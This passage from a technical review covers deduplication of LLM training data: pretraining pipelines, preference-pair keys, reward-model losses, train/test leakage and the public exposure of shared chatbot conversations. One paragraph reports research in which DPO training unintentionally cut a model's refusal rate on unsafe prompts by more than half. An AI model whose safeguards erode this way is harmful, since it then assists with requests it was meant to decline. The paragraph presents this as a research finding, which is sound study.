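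Repeating a small part of the data many times can do more harm. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters. In every run with repeats, 90% of the tokens came from documents used once and 10% from a smaller pool of documents used R times each. Raising R therefore meant repeating fewer documents more often. The damage was greatest at intermediate values of R. For the largest model, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. Across all the models, the worst case raised the prediction error by only 1% to 4%, but making up even a small difference in error takes a lot of computing. A model trained without repeats could have matched the largest model's worst result with 67% of the computing.

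The most damaging number of repeats was almost inversely proportional to model size. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because at about 60 billion parameters the fitted formula would make a single copy the most damaging number. The researchers do not treat the formula as an exact prediction for very large models.

### Olmo 3: three passes, then deliberate repetition

*Olmo 3* describes a current pipeline in unusual detail. The pipeline starts with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2007. Filters for spam, length, language and other features cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, and three deduplication passes follow. The team reports how much these passes removed in documents or bytes, not tokens.

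| Pass | Where it looks for copies | Removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Each snapshot, then all snapshots together | 67% of documents | 12.8 billion |
| MinHash | Within each of 32 shards | 23% of documents | 9.8 billion |
| Suffix array | Within each of 57 shards | 14% of text bytes | 9.7 billion |

(The report's appendix has slightly different figures, including 66% for the first pass and 56 shards for the last.)

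The exact pass, which takes little compute, comes first, and the suffix array comes last, to remove repeated text from pages that are otherwise distinct. Only the exact pass compares every document with every other, because the later passes process the data in 32 separate portions, called shards. If documents are assigned to shards at random, two near-copies have a one-in-32 chance of being in the same one. On average, almost nine of ten near-copies would remain, while a thousand would be reduced to 32. The MinHash pass must therefore remove mostly members of large clusters, and many smaller groups of near-copies probably survive it.

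The team then repeats some of the text on purpose. A simple classifier scores each page for quality, and the team sorts pages into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each. It drops the bottom 40% of each topic and uses better pages more often, using the top 5% up to seven times. The team reasons that heavily copied pages tend to be better than average, but that a direct quality score gives more control over what to repeat.

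To test this, the team trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On mathematics, repeating the best pages gave an error of 0.740 bits per byte, compared with 0.843 for the best of four simple quality cut-offs. On code, the figures were 0.719 and 0.880. (Bits per byte is another measure of prediction error, so lower is better.)

The final mix also repeats other sources, drawing 409 billion tokens from a 137-billion-token pool of code and 152 billion from a 34-billion-token pool of mathematical web pages. It uses only part of the Wikipedia pool. This fits the findings of *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), in which repeated mathematics largely substituted for new mathematics, whereas repeating Wikipedia text more than twice made predictions substantially worse.

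### K2-V2: near-copies across the whole collection

*K2-V2* (2025) describes an open 70-billion-parameter model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its developers searched for near-copies across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and curated sources such as Wikipedia, patents and court opinions. They began with 48.8 billion documents and used a Bloom filter to remove 17% as exact copies. They give the filter's capacity as a billion items, which is far too small for the whole collection, so they presumably ran many filters on separate parts of the data.

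The developers then used MinHash to compare documents across the entire collection. From each cluster of near-duplicates, they kept curated documents over web pages and recent versions over older ones. About 6.4 billion web documents remained.

The developers searched globally mainly to control how often the model trains on each document, which is possible once every document is unique. They also wanted to reduce memorisation and overlap with test data, and to avoid a known problem in which repeated data makes the error on test text rise partway through training.

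Like the Olmo team, they put some copies back, but they based the number mainly on how many duplicates they had found. A web document from a group of two to five duplicates counts three times in training, and the weight rises in steps to ten for groups of more than 1,000. They set these weights by judgement and small experiments. The top weight is odd, because when the developers inspected groups of 1,000 or more, they usually found disclaimers, terms and conditions, and other templates. It makes little practical difference, since these documents account for less than 0.01% of the training mix.

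The K2 data also repeats text in altered forms. One dataset consists of selected web pages with AI-written questions and answers added at the end, and the code collection includes the same files in three arrangements. A developer who counts only identical documents would miss this repetition.

### The whole corpus or one crawl at a time

K2-V2's global search conflicts with the results of the best-known experiment on the subject. When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, they expected better results from removing near-copies across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots. They worked from the newest snapshot to the oldest, deleting text that matched what they had already kept. This reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion of the remaining tokens. These models scored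 little better than models trained on data with no duplicates removed, and far below a model trained on RefinedWeb.

To find out why, the researchers took a snapshot from 2013 and compared the 31 billion tokens they had kept with 171 billion tokens from the text they had deleted. The deleted text produced the better model, and the kept text had more advertisements, keyword lists and bad formatting. This is probably because good pages from 2013 were often still online ten years later, so deduplication kept the copies in newer snapshots and deleted the ones from 2013. The 2013 text that remained was mostly text that no later crawl had found.

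The researchers then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb. They hypothesize that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing the copies in clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

The experiment does not show that training on the same page many times is harmless. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2% of 20 trillion, so a page with a copy in all 96 snapshots would appear in the sample fewer than two times on average. Training on all 20 trillion tokens would include it 96 times. The experiment mainly tested the effect of which pages ended up in the sample, and leaving copies in place favours pages that stay online for years. RefinedWeb, the standard of comparison, was not globally deduplicated either.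 *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* explains that its creators lacked the computing power, so they split Common Crawl into 100 parts and searched each part separately for duplicates.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, separated the effect of repetition from that of page choice more clearly. They took the 3.8-trillion-token dataset from the DataComp-LM project, which still contained many duplicates, reduced it to 138 billion tokens in several ways, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table gives each model's average over 22 tasks and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25.

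| How the researchers chose documents | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| At random, keeping or dropping each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| At random, after global deduplication | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| At random from the original dataset | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| One copy of the best documents, judged by a quality score and the number of copies | 46.1 | 46.0 |

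The first row shows that many copies do harm. But a random sample of the original dataset contains few copies and still beats a sample of the deduplicated one, because documents with more copies are more likely to be selected and tend to be better. The best selection method used the number of copies as evidence of quality, then kept only one copy of each document. This largely explains FineWeb's result and supports global deduplication, provided the developer has another way to favour good pages.

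Later corpora have been deduplicated either by snapshot or across all sources, for practical as well as experimental reasons. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb, citing its size and results, and so inherits its separate deduplication of each snapshot. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a single process that deduplicates within and across all pretraining sources. It uses hashes, then MinHash, then a check on edit distance, which it sometimes skips for very long or repetitive documents. The developers accept some false matches because they want to catch most copies and rerun the process whenever new data arrives.

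Searching in shards also leaves some copies, and how many depends on how the developer splits the data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the number in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, assuming that a program deletes every copy of a passage from any shard where it occurs more than once. A copy then survives only if no other copy lands in its shard. With N random shards and C copies, each copy survives with probability (1 - 1/N)^(C - 1). With 50 shards, a passage that occurs 20 times keeps about 14 copies, and one that occurs 200 times keeps about four.

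These Tencent researchers think the pattern is sensible but don't want it to depend on the number of shards. In a corpus already deduplicated with global MinHash, they found that lines occurring more than 20 times still made up 11% of the text. These were mostly templates and notices, while rarer repeats included quotations and ordinary paragraphs. Their method counts each passage across the whole corpus, then uses a similar formula to set how many copies to keep, keeping fewer of long passages. It had the best overall results of the methods they compared.

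### When different wording acts like a copy

All of these pipelines look for shared wording. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that semantic duplicates act more like exact ones as models become more capable. They first compared gradients, which show how training on a text would change a model's parameters. They altered 1,000 educational web texts by translating them into Chinese, French or German, dropping words, or changing letters. In weaker models, a translation's gradient was often no closer to the original's than an unrelated English text's gradient was. In stronger models, the gradients of the original and its translation pointed in increasingly similar directions.

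The researchers then embedded about 190 million documents from a deduplicated corpus and measured how close each one was to its nearest neighbour. Neighbours get closer as a collection grows. They did so at a predictable rate up to about a million documents, but much faster beyond ten million. In a corpus of AI-written text, the speed-up came at about a tenth of the size. Close neighbours aren't necessarily duplicates, as the two questions about ibuprofen show, so this is weaker evidence than the gradients.

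The paper estimates how many independent documents a dataset is worth to a model:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n - 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of the variation in gradients that meaning explains. Suppose ten million documents express one million meanings. The documents are equivalent to about 5 million independent ones if ρ is 0.1, but only 1.1 million if ρ is 0.8. The same dataset is therefore more repetitive for a model whose gradients depend more on meaning.

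The researchers measured the effect on training by repeatedly drawing from pools of between 100,000 and 100 million documents. Small pools hardly affected the smallest models, which had 34 million parameters, but the penalty rose quickly as model size approached 344 million. A developer who tests a dataset on small models could therefore underestimate the harm to a large model. A correction with three fitted parameters predicted the error to within 0.77% on average, or 0.90% when the researchers estimated the pool size from the similarity of neighbours.

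This last experiment used exact copies because the researchers could not train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates, so it doesn't test whether translations or paraphrases harm training. The largest models also trained on about ten times as much text as the smallest. They therefore trained on each document in a pool more often, which could account for much of the rising penalty. The gradient experiment is good evidence that stronger models treat a translation more like its original, but that doesn't mean developers should delete translations, since a model needs French text to learn French.

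### Conversations enter later

User conversations are mostly absent from these comparisons. *Olmo 3* reserves chat data for midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining run, and for later stages. The team held it back because there is too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens, and because it affects test results enough to obscure the value of other sources. Real conversations still influence which web pages the model trains on, because the team used WildChat as one of the examples of good text when it trained the quality classifier.

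Data added after pretraining may also get a less thorough check for duplicates. *K2-V2* describes a collection of more than 250 million mathematical problems for midtraining as unique, based only on exact matching. Pretraining could therefore include one clean copy of the harbour article, and later stages could add it again with every session in which a user pasted it. The pretraining tools can keep the newest of several similar pages, but they have no rule for two sessions that share an article and differ in everything else.

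## Deduplicating fine-tuning and preference data

Unlike a web page, which is one block of text, a fine-tuning or preference record contains a prompt, often with the earlier turns of a conversation, and one or two answers. Two records can match in one part and differ in the others, so before running any of the algorithms described above, a developer has to decide which parts to compare, known as the *key*.

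### The prompt, one answer or both

Suppose the preference data already contains the harbour session from Section 1, in which the user preferred answer B to answer A, and a second user's record arrives. The table shows the result of exact matching under three keys.

| The second record has | Prompt only | Prompt and chosen answer | Prompt, chosen and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answers and the same choice | Removed | Removed | Removed |
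| The same chosen answer, but a new rejected one | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| The same answers and the opposite choice | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| The same request, with two new answers | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| The request in slightly different words | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Matching on the prompt alone suits reinforcement learning, where a record is only a prompt. In preference data, this discards a human judgement whenever two people make the same request, even if they judged different answers. Matching on both the prompt and the answer suits SFT, but if 50 records contain the same question with 50 different answers, the model trains on that question 50 times. The repetition may be useful for a request such as writing a poem, but it is mostly wasted on a factual question such as what the capital of Australia is.

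Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, matched on the prompt and both answers. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained a family of reward models on 26 million of them. Their program compares the whole conversation history, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, and drops a pair only if all three match an earlier one. They do not report how many pairs it dropped. (The first Skywork-Reward dataset overlapped with the RewardBench test, but that is a matter for decontamination.)

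Because this key includes the choice, deduplication keeps only one record of each choice for a given comparison. If seven people prefer A to B and three prefer B to A, one record remains on each side and the majority becomes a tie. The same would happen with a vote of 99 to 1.

Later steps in the Skywork pipeline probably remove many of these ties. In the large automatic stage, one filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with both a reward model trained on human-verified data and a second automatic judge. At most one of two opposite labels for the same answers can pass, but the choice then depends on model output, and the vote count is lost. For an experimental version, the team also reversed the labels of some discarded pairs and added them back, which raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing one of two contradictory pairs makes it an exact copy of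 the other, so a developer who does this should deduplicate again afterwards.

CuratorKIT, the data-preparation tool by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), uses a different deduplication key for each data type. For SFT records, it hashes the instruction and the output together. For preference pairs, it adds the chosen and rejected answers, so it leaves much the same copies as the Skywork rule. For GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same prompt, it hashes the instruction with all the answers in the group. Two groups of sampled answers are almost never identical, so this key leaves nearly every repeated prompt in place.

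The SFT key, as the paper describes it, omits the field in which CuratorKIT can store a context passage. Two records might ask "Is this review positive or negative?" about different reviews stored in that field, and both have the answer "positive". If the software follows the description, it gives both records the same key and deletes one. After the exact pass, a developer can run MinHash on three-character shingles with a threshold of 0.85. Long English texts share many three-character runs even when they have no sentence in common, so a much lower threshold would risk treating different texts as duplicates.

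For preference data, it would make more sense to match records on the prompt and the two answers, in either order, and to record separately which answer was chosen. The program could then count repeated judgments as votes instead of deleting them.

### Successive turns of one session

None of these keys handles comparisons from successive turns of a session well, because each unrolled prompt begins with the entire previous prompt. If the harbour user then asks for a headline, the new prompt also contains the article and the first request.

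If a session has n exchanges of equal length, the unrolled records contain 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 exchanges, of which only n are distinct. The repeated share is (n - 1)/(n + 1), or a third for two exchanges and 82% for ten. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* measured a very similar quantity in 5,000 WildChat conversations by counting the tokens repeated when a program resends the history at every turn. The median repeated share was 22% in conversations of two to four turns, 84% in those of 10 to 19, and 92% in those of 20 to 49. The paper is about the cost of running a model, but unrolled training records repeat text in the same way.

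MinHash will often flag two records from the same conversation as duplicates, because the later prompt contains the earlier one. If the article and first request take up 920 words and the next exchange adds 80, the two prompts have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.92, although one asks for a summary and the other for a headline. Comparing only the user's latest message also produces false matches, since "now make it shorter" appears in thousands of unrelated sessions. A program can avoid both errors by comparing the latest message and the history separately, and flagging a record only if both match.

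In SFT, the repeated opening mostly wastes compute, since developers commonly exclude the prompt from the loss. They can also keep the conversation as one record and train on each of the model's answers, so the article appears once. Preference pairs are harder to combine this way. Even if developers keep them all, ten comparisons from one session are weaker evidence than ten from different people, because they share a user, a topic and most of their text.

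### How common copies are among real prompts

Section 2 gave two figures for 13,197 WildChat prompts, 5.81% for exact matching and 31.32% for MinHash, but it's unclear what these percentages measure. The paper reports that exact matching "captures 5.81% of duplicates" but gives no total number of duplicates. If the figures were shares of such a total, a third method must have found the duplicates that MinHash missed, and the paper doesn't mention one. They are more likely shares of all the prompts, or about 770 and 4,130 prompts. Even then, the count could include every copy in a group or all but one, and for groups of two the first count is twice the second. The author's company makes a deduplication engine, so measurements from other sources would be useful.

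Researchers have cleaned WildChat for their own purposes. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) starts from a release with 3,199,860 conversations. Removing those with a repeated hash cut the total by 10%, to 2,869,082. Another 758,979 were already in an earlier WildChat release, so a developer who combined the two without checking for overlap would have duplicated those conversations. A 7-gram filter for frequently repeated queries then removed 76% of the remaining 1,016,665 English conversations, leaving 247,830.

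Automated use probably accounts for most of that last cut. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains models to imitate users, counted 7-grams in the first message of each WildChat conversation and found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes large families of such prompts from programs that generate images or label data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that people also repeat their own and one another's prompts on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers.

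Exact copies make up perhaps 5% to 10% of WildChat, while estimates for near-copies range from about a third to three-quarters. The three-quarters figure comes from a filter that can also remove different requests written from the same template. WildChat's mix of human users and automated scripts may differ from that of a commercial chatbot, so a developer would have to measure duplication in its own traffic.

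### What repeated pairs do to the scores

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A - r_B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

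L = -ln σ(r_chosen - r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 if the model scores both answers equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points lower.

The loss for a dataset is the sum of the losses of its records, so a pair that appears k times has k times the weight. If one of 10,000 distinct pairs has 500 copies, it makes up 4.8% of the loss when training starts. Its influence fades as the model learns it, because the gradient from each copy is proportional to 1 - σ(r_chosen - r_rejected), which falls from 0.5 when the two rewards are equal to 0.05 when the chosen answer's reward is three higher. By then the model may have learned to reward whatever distinguishes the chosen answer, such as its length, and will apply that preference to other prompts.

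Copies with different labels also carry information about how strongly people prefer an answer. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, write the loss for a pair with several labels using the number of wins on each side. With d for the score gap r_A - r_B, and w_A and w_B for the wins, it is:

L = -w_A ln σ(d) - w_B ln σ(-d)

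The loss is lowest where σ(d) = w_A/(w_A + w_B), or d = ln(w_A/w_B). If ten near-copies split 7 to 3 in favor of A, the best gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and the model predicts that 70% of people prefer A.

Now suppose the developer keeps one of the ten at random. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. Training pushes A's score up without limit in 70% of cases and B's in the other 30%. Over many similar clusters, these errors partly cancel, since one network scores all the answers. But the developer can't tell from the remaining record whether the vote was split 7 to 3 or unanimous.

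According to Lin and colleagues, most public preference datasets have this problem from the start, because each pair appears only once. They calculate that when the true share is between 30% and 70%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on how much confidence the developer wants. Paying annotators for that many labels is too expensive. Ten copies of a user's request provide only ten labels, and a 7-to-3 split among them is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 89%. But if ten different people made the choices, the copies still provide repeated measurements at no cost to the developer.

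### Copies of an answer in different pairs

Near-copies of an answer can change a reward model even if no comparison pair appears twice. Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. They prefer romance to art 60% of the time, romance to food 60% of the time, and art to food 75% of the time. Romance wins an average of 60% of its comparisons and art wins 57.5%. If we add a slightly reworded copy of the food description and people's preferences stay the same, romance still averages 60%. Art rises to 63.3% and moves into first place, because it now has two opponents that it beats 75% of the time.

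Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method has this weakness. When every pair of answers has been compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit with a small penalty on large scores ranks answers by their average win rate, which depends on which other answers are in the dataset. Adding a copy of an answer affects the result mainly when people disagree in ways that no single set of scores can fit, as in the Paris example.

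Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. A near-copy therefore takes most of its weight from the answer it resembles. In their two-dimensional illustration, an answer has a weight of 0.375 before a near-copy is added, and the two have a combined weight of 0.42 afterwards. The researchers prove that, with these weights, small enough differences between copies have only a small effect on the scores.

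They also tested the method on real text about Paris, using a language model both to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator. Adding near-copies moved the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard method, but barely changed the averages under the weighted method. The experiment covers one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. The proof also assumes many comparisons between every two answers, whereas a new answer usually appears in only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first, so that each group has enough comparisons.

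### Copies on both sides of a split

Developers usually hold out some pairs to test the reward model. If they choose 10% at random, each copy of a held-out record has a 10% chance of being held out too. For a record from a cluster of m copies, all the others are held out with probability 0.1^(m - 1), so the probability that at least one is in the training data is:

P = 1 - 0.1^(m - 1)

If 10% of records are held out at random, a held-out record has a 90% chance of having a copy in the training set when it belongs to a duplicate cluster of two, and a 99% chance when it belongs to a cluster of three. If 31% of all records belonged to clusters of two, about 28% of the held-out set would have a copy in training.

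A reward model can score well on a held-out comparison by recalling a copy from its training data if the two copies have the same label, but recall may lower its score when people disagree about which response is better. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A. A model that learned the majority view would match 70% of held-out choices, but one that repeated the single label it had seen would match only 58% on average (0.7² + 0.3²). The test score is therefore an unreliable estimate of how the model would do on new requests, and can be too high or too low.

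The remedy is to find the clusters first and then assign each one whole to training or testing. CuratorKIT instead shuffles the records that survive its filters and splits them. Its exact deduplication keeps records that share a prompt but have different answers, so these can end up in both the training and test sets unless a later filter catches them.

The clusters for a split can be broader than those for deletion. If a program wrongly links two unrelated records, deletion loses one of them, but a split only puts both on the same side. It therefore makes sense to delete only close copies but to keep all records with similar prompts together when splitting, including successive turns of one session. However, the chains described in Section 2 can link much of a dataset into one cluster. A template with 81,196 conversations would also dominate any test set that included it, so the developer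 needs to cap such a cluster or average the test results by cluster.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* and *Flipping the Dialogue* both use a simpler alternative, which is to split the data by user. This keeps each person's retries and follow-ups in the same split, but copies of a prompt that many people took from the same website can still land in different splits. Both projects therefore filtered out repeated prompts before splitting. *Flipping the Dialogue* measured a 7-gram overlap of 4.19% between the first messages in its training and test sets. That is low, but 7-gram overlap is a poor measure of paraphrasing.

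A developer can also create close neighbours on purpose. In the early stage of the Skywork pipeline, Liu and colleagues tested each reward model on human-verified pairs and, for each pair it got wrong, added up to eight similar new pairs to the next round of labelling. They also used the human-verified pairs to choose the best version of the model, so its accuracy on those pairs is probably slightly inflated. The published comparisons use separate benchmarks.

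### Near-identical answers within one pair

The two answers in a single preference pair can also be duplicates or near-duplicates of each other. If they are identical, a reward model always gives them the same score, so it learns nothing from the pair and the developer can delete it. If they differ by a few words, the pair's usefulness depends on which words differ. A choice between "The council voted on Tuesday" and "The council voted on Thursday" has a right and a wrong answer, but a preference between "The council voted on Tuesday" and "On Tuesday, the council voted" is close to random.

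Measures of shared wording can't distinguish these cases. In RM-Bench, the reward-model test from Section 1, some wrong answers are right answers with a few words changed to introduce a factual error. A filter that removed all pairs with similar answers would also remove the training examples most like that test.

Lin and colleagues filter by score gap instead of wording. They train an initial reward model, measure the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and train a new model on the pairs with larger gaps. To test whether the gap reflects real agreement, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, 12 times each. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but for less than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained on the filtered data predicted preferences more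 reliably, even though they had less data. The paper's mathematical argument is weaker, because it averages the reliability of the labels and the size of the gaps separately even though each depends on the other.

A small gap can also mean that the initial model missed the decisive word. Liu and colleagues treat low confidence as a reason to relabel a pair rather than drop it. In one comparison, adding pairs checked by human annotators raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while adding pairs checked only by language models raised it by 0.1. Relabelling is expensive, but it can catch the difference between "Tuesday" and "Thursday", which neither a text filter nor a weak reward model can do reliably.

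Near-identical answers cause a further problem in direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO loss depends on how much more the chosen answer's log-probability has risen than the rejected answer's, compared with a fixed reference model, so the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely. For example, if the chosen answer's log-probability drops by 2 and the rejected answer's by 5, the difference increases by 3 and the loss goes down, although the chosen answer is now about seven times less likely.

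Arka Pal and colleagues showed in *Smaug* (February 2024) that DPO is at particular risk of making the chosen answer less likely when it differs from the rejected one by only a few tokens. Up to the first difference, the two answers' contributions to the loss cancel out. After it, DPO lowers the probability of the remaining tokens in the rejected answer. The chosen answer continues with the same tokens in almost the same context, so their probability tends to fall there too. The researchers' fix, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

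In October 2024, Noam Razin and colleagues studied the wider effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* and called it likelihood displacement. The probability that the chosen answer loses can shift to an answer with the opposite meaning. In one example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" much more likely. In another, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals to others reduced its refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The researchers traced the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model, and found that removing those pairs reduced it.

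Lin and colleagues extended their filter to DPO the following year, replacing the reward model's scores with DPO's implicit rewards. A developer who uses both a reward model and DPO may therefore want to treat the same pair differently for each. The Tuesday and Thursday answers are useful for training a reward model, but in DPO they need a safeguard such as the one in DPO-Positive.

### Reasons to keep copies

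The main argument for keeping repeated requests is that their frequency shows what users want, as with the tax form in Section 1. Deduplication gives a common request and a rare one equal weight, although handling the common one badly affects far more users. Repeated requests with different answers also help separate the quality of an answer from the difficulty of the question.

Request logs are a poor record of what people want if scripts send many of the requests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found large spikes in WildChat requests after September 2024, along with large increases in conversations that looked like automated calls on a template. Removing the templated conversations cut the spikes by more than half. Counting users instead of requests didn't solve the problem, because the number of apparent users also rose and stayed unusually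 high after the filtering. The researchers left the later data out of their main analysis.

There is also a statistical reason to keep some near-copies. Procaccia and colleagues require their method to ignore a copy only when the dataset already reflects the population's true preferences. When the dataset contains few votes, another person's judgement of a nearly identical answer adds new information. User sessions usually produce datasets like this, since most pairs have one vote.

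### Removing, merging, capping and down-weighting

A developer can treat a cluster of copies in several ways. The table shows the result of each for ten copies of a pair whose labels split 7 to 3 in favour of A. The weight is relative to that of a pair that appears once.

| Treatment | What training uses | Best score gap for A over B | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 7 votes to 3 | 0.85 | 10 |
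| Keep one at random | One vote, for A in 70% of cases | No limit, in the direction of that vote | 1 |
| Drop exact repeats, including the choice | 1 vote to 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Merge into the majority label | One vote for A | No limit | 1 |
| Merge into a shared label | 70% for A, 30% for B | 0.85 | 1 |
| Cap at five, at random | Between 5 to 0 and 2 to 3 | Varies with the sample | 5 |
| Give each copy a tenth of its weight | 7 votes to 3, at reduced weight | 0.85 | 1 |

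Removing duplicates is the simplest option and works well when the copies don't contain separate judgements, as with identical SFT examples or repeated prompts for reinforcement learning. It is the worst of the four approaches for preference data. Even dropping only exact repeats of a labelled pair does more harm than it appears to, because it systematically turns majorities into ties.

Merging the votes into a shared label keeps the 7-to-3 split in one record, but the training software has to accept fractional labels, and the developer has to choose one wording of the prompt and answers to represent the cluster. Choosing one wording is harmless for exact copies, but if the program has put "Tuesday" and "Thursday" in the same cluster, merging combines votes about two different answers.

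Down-weighting gives the same result as a shared label when the copies are exact, since ten votes at a tenth of the weight add up to the same loss. It keeps every wording, so it is safer for near-copies, but the model still processes all ten records. The developer can also choose a total weight between one and ten. For example, dividing each copy's weight by the square root of the cluster size would give this cluster a total weight of about 3.2, so popular requests would still count for more without dominating.

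Capping is a cruder way to get a similar compromise. *Would this change your answer?* groups WildChat prompts by the first 100 characters of the user's text and keeps at most five from each group. This limits the large template families with very little computing and leaves nearly all ordinary prompts alone. It would fail on the harbour article if users pasted the article before typing their request, because requests for a summary, a headline and a translation would all begin with the same 100 characters. Capping can also misrepresent the votes. If five of the ten records are drawn at random, there is a one-in-twelve chance that all five favour A and the same chance that most favour B.

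For preference data from user sessions, the best choice is probably to merge or down-weight records within a cluster, count one vote per person where the developer can identify people, and cap the total. This requires the counts, which ordinary deduplication discards. CuratorKIT writes every rejected record to a file with the reason for rejection, so a developer can count the votes later.

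## Why conversations and public web text are hard to separate

The methods in the previous section compare sessions with one another. Comparing sessions with web text is harder because text moves in both directions. Users paste articles, code, exam questions and prompt templates into sessions. They also post the model's answers on forums, publish whole conversations through share links and sometimes agree to let researchers release them. When a session matches a web page, either could be the original, or both could be copies of something older.

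### How conversations reach the web

ShareGPT was a website where ChatGPT users could publish a conversation and share the link. In 2023, the developers of Vicuna, an early open chat model, fine-tuned it on about 70,000 of these conversations. WildChat was a research project from the start. According to *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), its creators gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. In return, users explicitly agreed to the release of their conversations without identifying details.

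Share links publish conversations with much less deliberation. The share button saves a snapshot of the conversation at its own web address, which anyone with the link can read. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose website published the links automatically. Google had also indexed over 4,500 ChatGPT conversations, although users had chosen to make those discoverable. OpenAI withdrew the option, which its head of security said gave people too many chances to share things by accident (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*).

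The figure of 4,500 was probably an early count. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, puts the total at almost 100,000. Nolan's report is about a similar incident in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up shared Claude conversations. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports at least 200 of these. Anthropic replied that search engines find only the links people have posted publicly, and that third parties may archive them. The conversations soon disappeared from Google's results, but many of the links still worked. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) describes documents made with Claude that remained searchable, including business plans and a clinical trial plan.

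A search listing doesn't prove that a conversation is in anyone's training data. Southern (2026), in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, found that the Claude chat pages had a "noindex" header, which instructs search engines to leave a page out of results. But the site's robots.txt file barred Google from opening the pages, so Google never read the header. A search engine can still list the address of an unopened page if other sites link to it. A training crawler that obeys robots.txt would therefore have collected the links but not the conversations, except where a user had pasted the text into a forum post.

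### Published coding sessions

Programmers publish their sessions with coding agents on a larger scale. These agents are language models that can read and edit files and run commands. For *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) gathered sessions from the agent service of GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They did not ask the programmers to opt in, because GitHub displays these sessions publicly and its policies allow people to collect public data. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) used only sessions whose programmers had agreed to public logging. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) adds chat histories exported by a tool called SpecStory.

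| Collection | Conversations | Repositories | How they became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | 363,624 | 40,565 | GitHub shows them on a tab of each public repository |
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 | Over 700 | A logging tool saves them to a branch of the repository |
| SpecStory exports | 14,789 | 1,441 | Programmers upload the exported files with their code |

(Richards and colleagues call each run of the agent a session and count 635,886 of them. The table counts conversations, which can include several runs.)

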